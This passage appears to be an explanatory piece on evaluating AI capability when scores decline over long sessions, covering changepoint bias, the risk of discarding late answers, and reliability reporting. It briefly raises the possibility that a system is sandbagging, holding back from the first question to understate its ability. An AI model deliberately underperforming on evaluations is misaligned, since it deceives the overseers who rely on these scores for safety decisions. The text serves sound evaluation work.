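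The score before the drop tends to be too high, because a changepoint search picks the split with the biggest difference in score, which is often just after a lucky stretch. An evaluator can avoid this bias by finding the changepoint in half of the runs and calculating the earlier score from the other half. Asking all 200 questions in small batches, each in a fresh session, would be better still, because it covers every question and doesn't depend on where the drop seemed to begin.

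Discarding the late answers risks overstating ability, as effort-moderated scoring does. It would also let a developer improve a disappointing result by finding a decline and deleting the answers that show it. Evaluators should decide before the runs begin what counts as a decline and which score to use if they find one.

The interpretation of the earlier 70% score depends on why the score fell. If the long context explains the drop, 70% is a reasonable estimate of ability in short sessions. If the system was sandbagging, 70% is closer to a minimum, since the system may have been holding back from the first question. When a safety decision depends on whether ability exceeds 60%, the evaluator should treat this system as above the limit without waiting to find out why its score fell.

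Averages can also hide a loss of reliability. In Froger and colleagues' programming tasks, GPT-5.4's average success rate was only 0.2 points lower in long sessions, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A report should also state how many runs declined and where each drop began. A customer can split the work into smaller batches if the average is 56% because every run declined at about item 120, but smaller batches may not help much if some runs collapsed at item 20 and others never did.
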